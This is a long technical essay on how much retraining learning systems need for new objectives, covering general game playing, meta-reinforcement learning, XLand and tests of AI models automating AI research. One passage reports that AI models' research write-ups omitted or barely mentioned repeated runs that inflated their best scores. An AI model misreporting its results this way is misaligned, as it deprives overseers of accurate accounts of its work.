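The researchers chose the domains, which limits what we can conclude from their successes. If an algorithm learned all of 150 objectives drawn at random from a large collection, we could be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 2% of the collection. But the DreamerV3 tasks are not a random sample. Two of the eight domains contain the same Atari games with different amounts of play, and two others use the same suite of simulated control problems. None is a board game, but all share board games' advantages of exact scores and fast practice.

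Researchers usually pick domains where they expect a method to work, and they have little reason to publish the ones where it failed. Marcus recommends preregistering experiments and reporting failures systematically. Without these records, an audit can reveal how much help a successful program received, but not how many other objectives would have needed more. It also can't show that the help was necessary unless someone removes it and retrains the program. DreamerV3's Minecraft result is more convincing than most because the task was a well-known unsolved problem and the researchers did not tune for it.

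### Whether machines can do the engineering

If AI systems could adapt a learning algorithm to each new objective, the human part of the retraining cost would shrink. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on improving training methods in general, which is harder than choosing settings for a new game but involves many of the same skills. (Another approach is to let a machine discover the learning rule itself.)

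*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a way of further training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew the human method, scored higher by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the human method's result.

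Both of the original models were also trained repeatedly in nearly identical runs, and their results benefited from the luckiest scores. If a useless change leaves the average score the same and results vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 points better. The write-ups barely mentioned the repeats or left them out. This is another case of unreported failures, so people have to check the work, which adds back some of the human effort.

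AI systems do much better at engineering with a clear measure of success. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, randomly assigned people to work with one of two models on making a training script run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities of public models that matter for AI research. METR's original measurements had shown that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long people take, doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

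Models have made less progress where success depends on judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the open-ended research.

Evidence from inside companies points to a larger effect, though outsiders can't examine most of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October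 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Automation will therefore probably reduce the work of relearning unevenly. Adapting a system to make a program run faster needs little human judgement, because every attempt can be scored by timing the program. Adapting one to design useful evaluations still needs experts to judge the results. This difference would not by itself count against the strong thesis, because the extra work comes from the difficulty of recognising success rather than from having that goal. A hired agent that designed evaluations only for the pay would need the same experts to learn the job.

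## Competitions in which a program meets an unseen game

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game, written in a formal language, only shortly before it has to play. It has a few minutes to prepare and then plays without human help, so no engineer can adapt it to that game. The developers can work as long as they like beforehand on methods that serve every game (the fixed cost *F*), but the short preparation time limits the cost *c* of adapting to each one. These contests therefore show how well a program can do with almost no time to retrain.

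### The Stanford competition

The main contest, the International General Game Playing Competition, ran every year from 2005 to 2016 (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, *Regular Games*, 2026). Programs typically had ten minutes before the first move. Each game was written in the Game Description Language, developed at Stanford University. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) explains that a description is a list of logical facts and rules, in which a few keywords have fixed meanings. *Init* marks the facts that hold at the start, *legal* rules give the moves a player may make, and *next* rules give the position that follows. For example, a *next* rule can make a square empty when a player moves a piece off it. Other rules determine when the game ends and give each player a *goal* value from 0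 to 100.

The language separates the objective from the environment unusually clearly, because a programmer could reverse a game's objective by changing only the *goal* rules. The experiments with learning programs instead compared whole games, whose environments also differ.

In 2005 and 2006, the winning programs extracted general-purpose heuristics from the rules and used them in a search that assumed the opponent would make the best reply. From 2007, every winner except the last used a method called UCT, according to Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*. UCT builds a tree of possible moves. Each simulation adds a position to the tree, plays random legal moves from there to the end of the game, and records the result. At each position already in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

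*V* + *C* × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *V* is the move's average result so far, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *C* is a constant. AlphaZero's search uses a similar formula, but with a trained network in place of the random playouts.

A random playout needs no knowledge beyond the rules and no retraining when the goal changes. If someone reverses the goal of a game, the same playouts produce the opposite scores. UCT is therefore a planner with a replaceable objective that runs on ordinary computers, at least for small games.

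It still doesn't work equally well for every goal because, like MuZero, it does poorly when points are rare. If random play reaches a scoring position once in a million games, ten thousand random playouts have only about a 1% chance of reaching one.

Before 2020, attempts to replace playouts with learned heuristics had little success. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) attributes this to slow learning and to the lack of game-related features in the description language. In *Assessing the Potential of Classical Q-learning in General Game Playing*, Wang, Emmerich and Plaat (2018) trained a program that stores a value for every move in every position it has met. After 5,000 matches of tic-tac-toe, it won only about 55% of the time against a random opponent, and it needed about 20,000 matches to reach 86%.

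### Learned heuristics under a time limit

Goldwaser and Thielscher adapted AlphaZero to build a neural network automatically from the description of any game in which players see the whole position. They trained it on one desktop computer and tested it against plain UCT, with two seconds per move for each side. In Breakthrough, where a player wins by getting a piece to the far side of the board, the adapted program won 49 or 50 of 50 games after just over 10 hours of training. It was well ahead after an hour, though that is six times the usual preparation time. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, it never overtook UCT in 30 hours of training.

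Goldwaser and Thielscher came closest to comparing two objectives in one environment with their Pac-Man game. One player controls Pac-Man and two others control the ghosts that chase him. The program learned to play the ghosts very well but was much less convincing as Pac-Man. They suggest this is because ghosts can simply move towards their target, whereas escaping takes more planning. If so, the difference reflects how hard each goal is to achieve, which is consistent with the strong thesis.

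Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used much more computation for training in *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*. They connected Ludii, a system with more than 500 games, to Polygames, a framework for training by self-play. They trained a network for each of 15 games, using the same settings and 20 hours on 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores each time. The trained programs ran 40 simulations per move against a UCT opponent that ran 800. They won more than 95% of their matches in 10 of the games and more than 75% in three others.

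Two of the successes had unusual objectives. In Squava and Yavalath, a player wins with four pieces in a row but loses with three, and the trained programs won about 97% of their matches. The two failures seem to have more to do with how the software represented the games than with their objectives. In Fanorona, where the program won half its matches, the network could not distinguish between some moves that capture in different directions. In Lasca, where it won 3.5%, pieces form stacks, and representing these made the network more than 20 times as large as most of the others. Soemers and colleagues are unsure whether a smaller network would have been enough to fix the poor results.

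In *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing*, Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2024) measured how well a program plays after much shorter training. They trained a network on games between UCT programs to estimate the value of each position. A search using this network then played against plain UCT, with each side running 600 simulations per move. The table gives win rates for one of their two network designs. The long runs collected practice games for up to two hours on 20 processor cores. In the last column, plain UCT ran 6,000 simulations per move.

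| Game | 200 practice games | 1,000 practice games | Up to 2 hours | Up to 2 hours, stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, 6×6 | 4% | 74% | 99% | 94% |
| English draughts | 31% | 54% | 86% | 43% |
| Reversi | 25% | 28% | 88% | 68% |
| Breakthrough, 8×8 | – | – | 83% | 45% |
| Breakthrough, 10×10 | – | – | 51% | 9% |
| Hex, 9×9 | – | – | 10% | 0% |

Collecting 1,000 games and training on them took 45 seconds for Breakthrough and about four minutes for draughts and Reversi. Learning therefore overtakes plain search in under a minute on the smallest Breakthrough board, after a few minutes in draughts, and between four minutes and two hours in Reversi. On the largest Breakthrough board, learning only matches plain search after two hours. The goal of Breakthrough is the same on every board, so the increase in time must come from the size of the environment.

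These times are optimistic because both sides had the same number of simulations rather than the same amount of time. Maras and colleagues found that random playouts in their fast software took much less time than running the network, so equal time would favour plain search. Ten minutes of preparation on this hardware would probably let learning help in some small games but not in large ones.

### Language models that write the rules as code

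A newer approach uses a language model to prepare for the game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in ordinary English and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program to simulate the game, then corrected it until it passed every automatic test of its predictions against the records, or until the model had used 500 attempts. A tree search then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations with the finished program.

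Lehrach and colleagues compared this system with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The table gives the results of 100 matches in which the system moved first. The researchers invented the generalised versions of tic-tac-toe and chess, so the model could not have seen them in training.

| Game | Average model calls to write the code | Wins | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 5 (95 draws) | 0 |
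| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100 | 2 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 89 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | 5.2 | 100 | 92 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 100 | 100 |

The wins at backgammon and chess are weak evidence of strategic skill, because Gemini nearly always forfeited by failing to give a valid move. The results in Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search adds skill. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports a score of 29–1 in Connect Four in a small replication. All the model calls for the paper cost about $2. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train smaller models to write such code.

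If the model writes correct code to compute positions, it also avoids the errors that accumulate when it predicts each position itself. Świechowski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next position perfectly in over 95% of cases across 35 games. But if it were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of a 20-move sequence right only 36% of the time.

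The method failed at gin rummy. After 500 calls the program still passed only about 78% of its tests, and Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's complicated scoring. An objective can therefore require a lot of preparation simply because stating it takes a lot of code. This doesn't count against the strong thesis, because a hired agent would have to learn the same scoring rules.

Lehrach and colleagues also asked Gemini to write value functions, which needed no training but improved play in only two of the ten games. Instead of using search, they also tried training a policy for 10 million steps inside each simulated game. In the games where players see everything, the policy mostly lost to the untrained search, including every match of Connect Four. This is a weak test of learning, because the policy had practised only against random opponents and did not search.

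*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) separates the general part of a game-playing system from the part specific to each game. Language models repeatedly rewrote a search procedure meant for all games, while other copies wrote heuristics for individual games from their rules. The researchers compared each search procedure with a standard search that used the same heuristics, so that the procedure would not get credit for good heuristics. The resulting procedures ranked among the best in tests against 15 established methods on more than 400 environments, and they also worked well in unseen games. One search procedure can therefore serve many objectives if something else supplies the heuristics for each.

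### A missing rule about who wins

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the code has the right objective. Aguilar Martín studied a small war game with a tie-break rule that decides the winner by the material left when the game reaches its move limit. The rule decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of those between competent players. A program without the rule could pass every test based on random games, yet it scored 40.4% against a program with the correct rules, compared with the 50% or so expected in an equal match.

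If a rule affects a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that *N* test games all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. With *r* = 2.5%, this is about 60% for 20 games and 0.6% for 200. But even when the records included the rule's effects, the language models that Aguilar Martín tested failed to work out the rule. They coded it correctly when the description stated it, so their ease of adaptation depended on someone stating the objective in full.

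### Generated games and trained opponents

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents gg-bench, a benchmark in which language models play games they have not practised against opponents trained on those games. OpenAI's model o1 invented 1,000 two-player games and wrote code for them. For each usable game, the researchers trained an agent by self-play for a million steps and saved four versions during training. They kept the game only if one version beat another in more than 80% of their matches, and used the losing version as the opponent. This left 126 games, each with an opponent that a better player can beat.

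The language models received the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves, and played each game 30 times. GPT-4o won 9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 10%. Among models trained to reason at length, o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek-R1 won 33% and o1 won 36%. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Winning a third of the matches without practice shows that pretraining can replace some of the training for a new game. It doesn't show how much, because the opponents were deliberately not the strongest available. The filtering also cut combat games from 31% of the collection to 9%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to describe and code, and raised the share of games about numbers from 20% to 37%. The benchmark therefore favours objectives that are easy to state exactly.

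### Complete rules and small games

All of these programs receive the rules, so, like AlphaZero, they can score games exactly and practice quickly. Programs get less of this help in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions.

The games are also small. Soemers and colleagues point out that training on Taikyoku Shogi, which has a 36×36 board and 402 pieces per player, quickly causes memory problems. Yet training is harder to avoid in larger games. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes language-model agents that built and trained a program for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a commercial strategy game, until it rivalled top players. When the same models chose moves directly, they played much worse and took far too long for a live game.

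## Experiments in which a network learns how to learn

Researchers have also tried to build networks that learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error, without being given the rules. They use meta-training, in which a network practices learning. This lowers the cost *c* of each objective but raises the fixed cost *F*. The benefit depends on which objectives the practice prepares the network for.

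### Two nested loops

In meta-reinforcement learning, an inner loop learns one task and an outer loop improves the way the inner loop learns. A task combines an environment with an objective, so changing either makes a new task. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, let an agent attempt each task for a fixed number of episodes, which they call a trial. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise

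*J*(θ) = Σ ρ(*M*) × E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …].

The sum runs over the possible tasks *M*, ρ(*M*) is the probability of drawing task *M*, and the expectation is the agent's average discounted reward over a whole trial on that task. If two tasks are equally likely and the agent averages 10 on one and 4 on the other, *J* is 7.

An agent is scored on its rewards from the whole trial, so exploring early can raise its score. An agent that finds nothing in its first episode but reaches the goal in the next nine scores better than one that repeats the same bad guess ten times. The outer loop therefore favours agents that learn during the trial, although nobody has specified how they should learn.

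Tasks with a probability of zero contribute nothing to *J*, so the outer loop doesn't optimize the agent for them. The agent can still do well on them if they resemble the training tasks. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes that researchers generally assume the tasks have some fundamental similarities.

### How a network can learn with fixed weights

Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state and updates it at every step. The network receives each observation along with its last action, the reward, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. An ordinary learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks. The researchers then freeze the weights, so the network can adapt only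 by changing its hidden state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues published the same approach in the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

A small example shows how this can work. A two-armed bandit is a game with two levers, or arms, each of which pays out with some probability. Suppose the two probabilities always add up to 1, so a failure on one arm is evidence for the other. The hidden state is a single number *q*, which estimates the probability that arm 1 pays. After each pull, the network sets *x* to 1 if arm 1 paid or arm 2 failed, and to 0 otherwise. It then computes

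new *q* = *q* + α(*x* − *q*)

and pulls arm 1 next if *q* is at least 0.5, and arm 2 if not. The fixed weights encode α and the rule for choosing an arm.

The table shows two such networks that start with *q* = 0.5. For simplicity, the better arm always gives a reward and the other never does. The arms switch roles after the third pull.

| Pull | Better arm | α = 0.5: arm pulled | *q* afterwards | α = 0.1: arm pulled | *q* afterwards |
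|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.42 |

With α = 0.5 the network changes arms after one failure, and with α = 0.1 it changes after three. But the faster network would also abandon a good arm that failed once by chance, so the best α depends on how often the probabilities change. A network with a larger hidden state could use part of it to track how often they change and adjust α as it plays.

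Wang and colleagues found that a trained network does something similar. They gave it episodes of 100 pulls in which the probabilities changed either slowly or quickly. The network could tell which only from its rewards. It lost less reward than a simple learner with the best fixed α, 0.5. When they fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices, the estimated α was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The fit wasn't exact, so the network's procedure was probably somewhat different.

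### How good the learned procedures are

On bandits, networks trained this way do about as well as methods experts designed. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network that Duan and colleagues trained earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.4 for UCB1 (a standard formula for balancing exploration against reward) and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a nearly optimal method. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method's choices, so it could carry out a better procedure than the one the outer loop had found.

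The bandit algorithm UCB1 needs no training beyond the choice of one setting. Duan and colleagues trained their networks on bandits for up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000, which is up to 250 million pulls if the batch size counts pulls. Wang and colleagues trained on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, or 2 million pulls per run. However, they reported the average of the best 5 of 100 runs with different settings, so the whole search took about 200 million pulls.

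All this practice teaches the network which tasks are likely. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network whose meta-training succeeds completely will mimic the Bayes-optimal policy, the best one for a learner that knows in advance how common each task is. That knowledge can be a handicap on other kinds of task. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits whose probabilities added up to 1 and tested them on bandits with independent arms. These networks did worse than networks that had practised on independent arms, because the rule for *x* in the example above is wrong if both arms can be good.

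Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, which it saw through a simulated camera. It took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in its first episode in a maze and 39 in its second. They then tested it in larger mazes and allowed four times as many steps. It found the target in 97% of first episodes, compared with 99% in the small mazes. But its second route was as short as its first or shorter in 71% of large mazes, compared with 92% of small ones. The move to larger mazes therefore reduced the agent's ability to learn from its first attempt more than its ability to find the target.

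### A starting point that is quick to train

Freezing the weights is not essential. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for initial weights from which ordinary training works quickly. Their method, MAML, gives each task *i* a loss *L*ᵢ, which is low when performance is good. The inner loop takes a gradient step, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

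θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇*L*ᵢ(θ).

The outer loop then moves the starting point θ to reduce the losses that remain after those steps:

θ ← θ − β∇Σ *L*ᵢ(θ′ᵢ).

Here α and β are step sizes, and both gradients are taken with respect to θ.

The best starting point for further learning can be far from the best compromise between objectives. Suppose a system has one weight, objective A has the loss ½θ², and objective B has the loss 4.5(θ − 10)². Ordinary pretraining on both minimises the sum of the losses and ends at θ = 9, close to the ideal for B. After one step with α = 0.1, the loss is 32.8 for A and about 0.05 for B. MAML instead ends at θ = 1, and one step from there gives losses of 0.4 for A and 3.6 for B. Its starting point is close to the ideal for A because B is quick to learn from anywhere. Meta-training can therefore reduce the average loss after learning while increasing the loss on one of the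 objectives.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simulated robot called the half-cheetah, which had to run either forwards or backwards. Its body and the physics stayed the same, so only the objective changed. The average return was −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. Each gradient step used 20 attempts of 200 time steps, or 4,000 time steps. Ordinary pretraining on both directions was much less useful, and in some experiments it was worse than starting from random weights. A likely reason is that the two objectives require opposite actions in the same situation, so a policy trained on both doesn't learn to run in either direction.

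Meta-training took up to 500 updates, each with 40 tasks. If each task involved 20 attempts before the gradient step and 20 after it, that comes to 160 million time steps. In the experiments on running forwards or backwards, this training prepared the robot for only two objectives, and training a separate policy for each direction would have been an obvious alternative. MAML makes more sense for the experiments on running at a given speed, because the target speed could be anywhere in a continuous range.

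A network trained with MAML adapts by ordinary gradient steps, so if meta-training didn't cover an objective, a programmer can keep training the network with more data. To do the same with a recurrent network whose weights are frozen, the programmer would first have to unfreeze them.

### Copying another algorithm's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to imitate the process of learning. An ordinary algorithm first learned thousands of tasks separately, and the researchers saved the full record of each run, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from what came before it. Training minimised

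−Σ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the action the original agent took, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and *o*ₜ is the current observation. This is the policy term of AlphaZero's loss, with all the weight on the action that the original agent took.

The original agent keeps improving, so the transformer can predict its next action accurately only by anticipating the improvement. When the transformer acts on its own predictions in a new task, its performance rises over successive episodes while its weights stay fixed. Laskin and colleagues checked that this ability came from training on records of learning. The same transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to learn new tasks, because experts who already know where the goal is never demonstrate how to search for it.

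One of the environments is an unusually clean test of changed objectives, because the room never changes and only the positions of the key and door do. An agent in a dark room of 9 × 9 squares must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of their positions. The transformer showed no learning on new combinations after training on 1, 9 or 18 of them, and some learning after training on 37 to 151. It did best after training on 1,212 or 2,424 combinations, which are 18% and 37% of the total.

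In one version of the experiment, the original algorithm practised 2,048 combinations for 2,000 episodes each, or about 205 million steps in total. The transformer then learned new combinations much faster than the original algorithm had. But meta-training required the experience of 2,048 separate runs, so by the break-even formula it can't save experience overall until the transformer has learned at least 2,048 more objectives, and this family has only 4,513 left. It would break even sooner if someone needed the original 2,048 agents anyway.

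### Wider families in 2025 and 2026

Adaptation without changing the weights, as in Algorithm Distillation and RL², is now usually called in-context reinforcement learning. Recent systems cover much more varied tasks. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robotic hands, heating systems and simulated driving. They kept 46 other tasks from the same domains for testing.

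With up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstration for each unseen task, the model reached 78% to 102% of the expert's performance in four domains. It also scored 63 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a set of robot-arm tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert. These results understate what adaptation requires, because an expert for the new task must already exist. On familiar tasks, the model also improved without demonstrations, and in four domains it nearly matched the expert from its first episode.

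The design limits which tasks the model can handle. Polubarov and colleagues grouped tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions and gave each group its own input and output networks. In this model, a new objective is therefore easier to accommodate than a new environment. A new objective for a familiar robot can use the existing networks, but a robot with different joints and sensors would need new ones, which would have to be trained.

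Language models avoid this problem because they can take in any task that can be described in text. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on Mastermind and mazes. These games differ so much that a fixed strategy from one is of little use in another. *ICR-RL* (2025) instead uses a general-purpose model that predicts numbers from examples and was never trained on reinforcement learning. The paper contrasts this with OmniRL, an agent that needed massive pretraining on generated tasks. The general-purpose model also needed pretraining, but its developers had already done that for other purposes.

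### Learned update rules

Meta-training can also produce the learning algorithm itself. Reinforcement learning algorithms contain an update rule, which determines how experience changes an agent's weights. People have developed these rules over many years, but Oh, Hessel and colleagues tried to have a machine find one from data in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). A successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

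For DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual hand-written formula with a neural network, the meta-network. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent then minimises. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody fixes beforehand. The search for a good rule works as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so it is a useless rule at first.
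2. A large population of agents practises in different environments, and every agent learns by the current rule.
3. The researchers measure how well the agents perform and calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the result.
4. They make that change and repeat the process.

Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to find one rule, Disco57, and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then added those collections to the training set to find a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it worked with observations and actions very different from those in its training environments. More varied training environments also produced better rules.

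*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) puts the search for Disco103 at 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, about 123,000 core-hours, and the experience used to discover Disco57 at about 34 billion steps. Each new agent still starts from random weights. In the published Atari tests, an agent trained for 200 million steps on each game. A better learning rule can make this training more effective, but it doesn't give the agent any skill at the new game.

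Independent tests suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the conditions. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from the 2010s, on six games. Disco103 scored higher on average in two and lower in four. In Qbert it scored 874 to DQN's 409, but in the landing game LunarLander it scored 94 to DQN's 188. These tests used small networks, no images and only 4 million decisions per agent, all far from the conditions in which DeepMind found the rule. They therefore measure how widely the rule applies more than how well it performs at its best.

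Gaspard also searched for a new rule using 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The search took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 evaluation games, so training on meaningless games can still produce something general about learning. But it averaged lower than DQN on each of the six games that people had designed. Every action in the artificial games affected the reward immediately, which is poor preparation for a game like Acrobot, where an agent has to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal.

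*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) audited Disco103 by changing tasks partway through training. When Luo reversed the sign of the rewards, so that the agent had to pursue the opposite objective, both Disco103 and a standard algorithm called A2C finished close to the best possible score. In these simple games, then, even a conventional algorithm could relearn for the opposite objective. When Luo reversed the observations instead, Disco103 scored 0.99 and A2C only 0.33. Disco103 also recovered better than DQN after Luo reversed the effects of the actions, but DQN did slightly better once both could store the same amount of past experience.

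### What the advance payment covers

The table compares the experience used for meta-training with the experience used for each new task. The figures for RL² and MAML are upper estimates based on the published settings.

| Method | Meta-training (steps) | Each new task (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| RL², bandits | 250 million | 10 to 500 |
| MAML, half-cheetah | 160 million | 4,000 per gradient step |
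| Algorithm Distillation, key and door | 205 million | up to 15,000 |
| Vintix II | 710 million | 2,500, from an expert |
| DiscoRL (Disco57), Atari | 34 billion | 200 million |

For the first four methods, meta-training mostly does the retraining in advance, and only for tasks that resemble the ones in training. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) makes the same assumption for robots, stating that training and test tasks must be related because generalising to arbitrary tasks is unrealistic. DiscoRL's rule applies to a much wider range of tasks, but most of the learning must still be done separately for each one. This is probably a general trade-off, since a learner needs less experience with a task when it can assume more about it. The table can't establish this, however, because Atari games are also much harder than bandits.

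Another experiment by Laskin and colleagues shows how the choice of training tasks can favour some objectives over others that are equally hard. They trained networks on ten-armed bandits in which the good arm was nearly always odd-numbered, then tested them on bandits in which it was nearly always even-numbered. The network trained with RL² learned well on the training bandits but failed on the test bandits, even though a good arm is no harder to find when its number is even. By the test of symmetric goals, this network has a surcharge *e* for even-numbered arms.

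That disadvantage doesn't count against the strong thesis, because it came from the training tasks. Training the network mostly on tasks where the good arm was even-numbered would presumably produce the opposite result. Algorithm Distillation largely avoided the problem, doing nearly as well on even-numbered arms as the hand-designed method it had copied. This is probably because RL² maximised reward on the training tasks, where it helped to assume that the good arm was odd, whereas Algorithm Distillation copied a method that makes no such assumption.

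A designer can also widen the family of training tasks, as DeepMind did with its agent AdA, which practised on a vast range of generated tasks. For an objective outside any such family, someone can still run the outer loop again with new tasks or train on the objective directly. One can therefore still appeal to a general learning algorithm, but that algorithm is the slow outer loop, and the network may have to learn an objective that nobody prepared for at that loop's pace.

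## Training on millions of generated tasks

One way to prepare a network for unfamiliar objectives is to train it on such a wide range that almost any new one resembles one it has practised. A program can generate the millions of goals and scoring rules this takes, which are too many for people to write by hand. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes an attempt to do this, prompted by the need to train AlphaZero separately for each game.

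A network trained on a single goal can succeed with a routine that suits only that goal. A network of limited size has no room for a million separate routines, so training on millions of goals should favour skills that many of them share, such as finding an object and remembering where it is. Goals that need opposite behaviour may interfere during training, but if the network still learns the shared skills, a new goal should need little relearning.

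### How XLand generates goals

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional environment where players move and carry coloured objects. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) made each task from a world, a goal for each player, and policies for the other players. A generator lays out each world's floors and ramps on a grid of tiles, and even a 9 × 9 grid has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

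Goals consist of predicates, which are simple statements that are either true (1) or false (0) at any moment. Four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) apply to players, nine kinds of object and five colours of floor, which gives 212 predicates. A goal in the test set offers up to three options, and each option lists up to three predicates that must hold together, some of them negated. The reward in state *s* is

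*r*(*s*) = the maximum, over the options, of the minimum value of any condition in that option.

For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. If an agent stands empty-handed by the yellow sphere and sees an empty-handed opponent, the first option's two conditions have values of 0 and 1, and the second option's three conditions all have a value of 1. The minimums are 0 and 1, so the agent earns a reward of 1 for that step, the larger of the two minimums.

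The formula serves as the goal test, so a programmer doesn't have to write one. One network handles every goal because it takes the goal as an input, along with the view from the player's position.

### Choosing tasks and scoring agents

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from. The curriculum therefore tests each task with ten episodes played by the agent and ten by a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the agent reliably beats the random player, the random player does badly, and the agent rarely scores highly. Several agents train in parallel, and the system replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, slightly altering the copies' thresholds for accepting tasks.

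Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for achieving a goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again, which encouraged them to try changing things. Agents that started from scratch learned nothing useful without the curriculum and this reversal, so a huge variety of goals was not enough by itself.

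Games differ in how much reward is available, so the researchers divided each score by the score of the best mixture of trained agents for that goal. They reported percentiles instead of an average so that high scores in some games couldn't hide failures in others.

### Pursuing new goals without retraining

DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. On test games it had never played, the final agent scored at least 82% of the reference score in nine out of ten games, with a median of 112%. It earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues judged the rest impossible even for a person. But this is an easy standard to meet, because one rewarding step out of 900 is enough.

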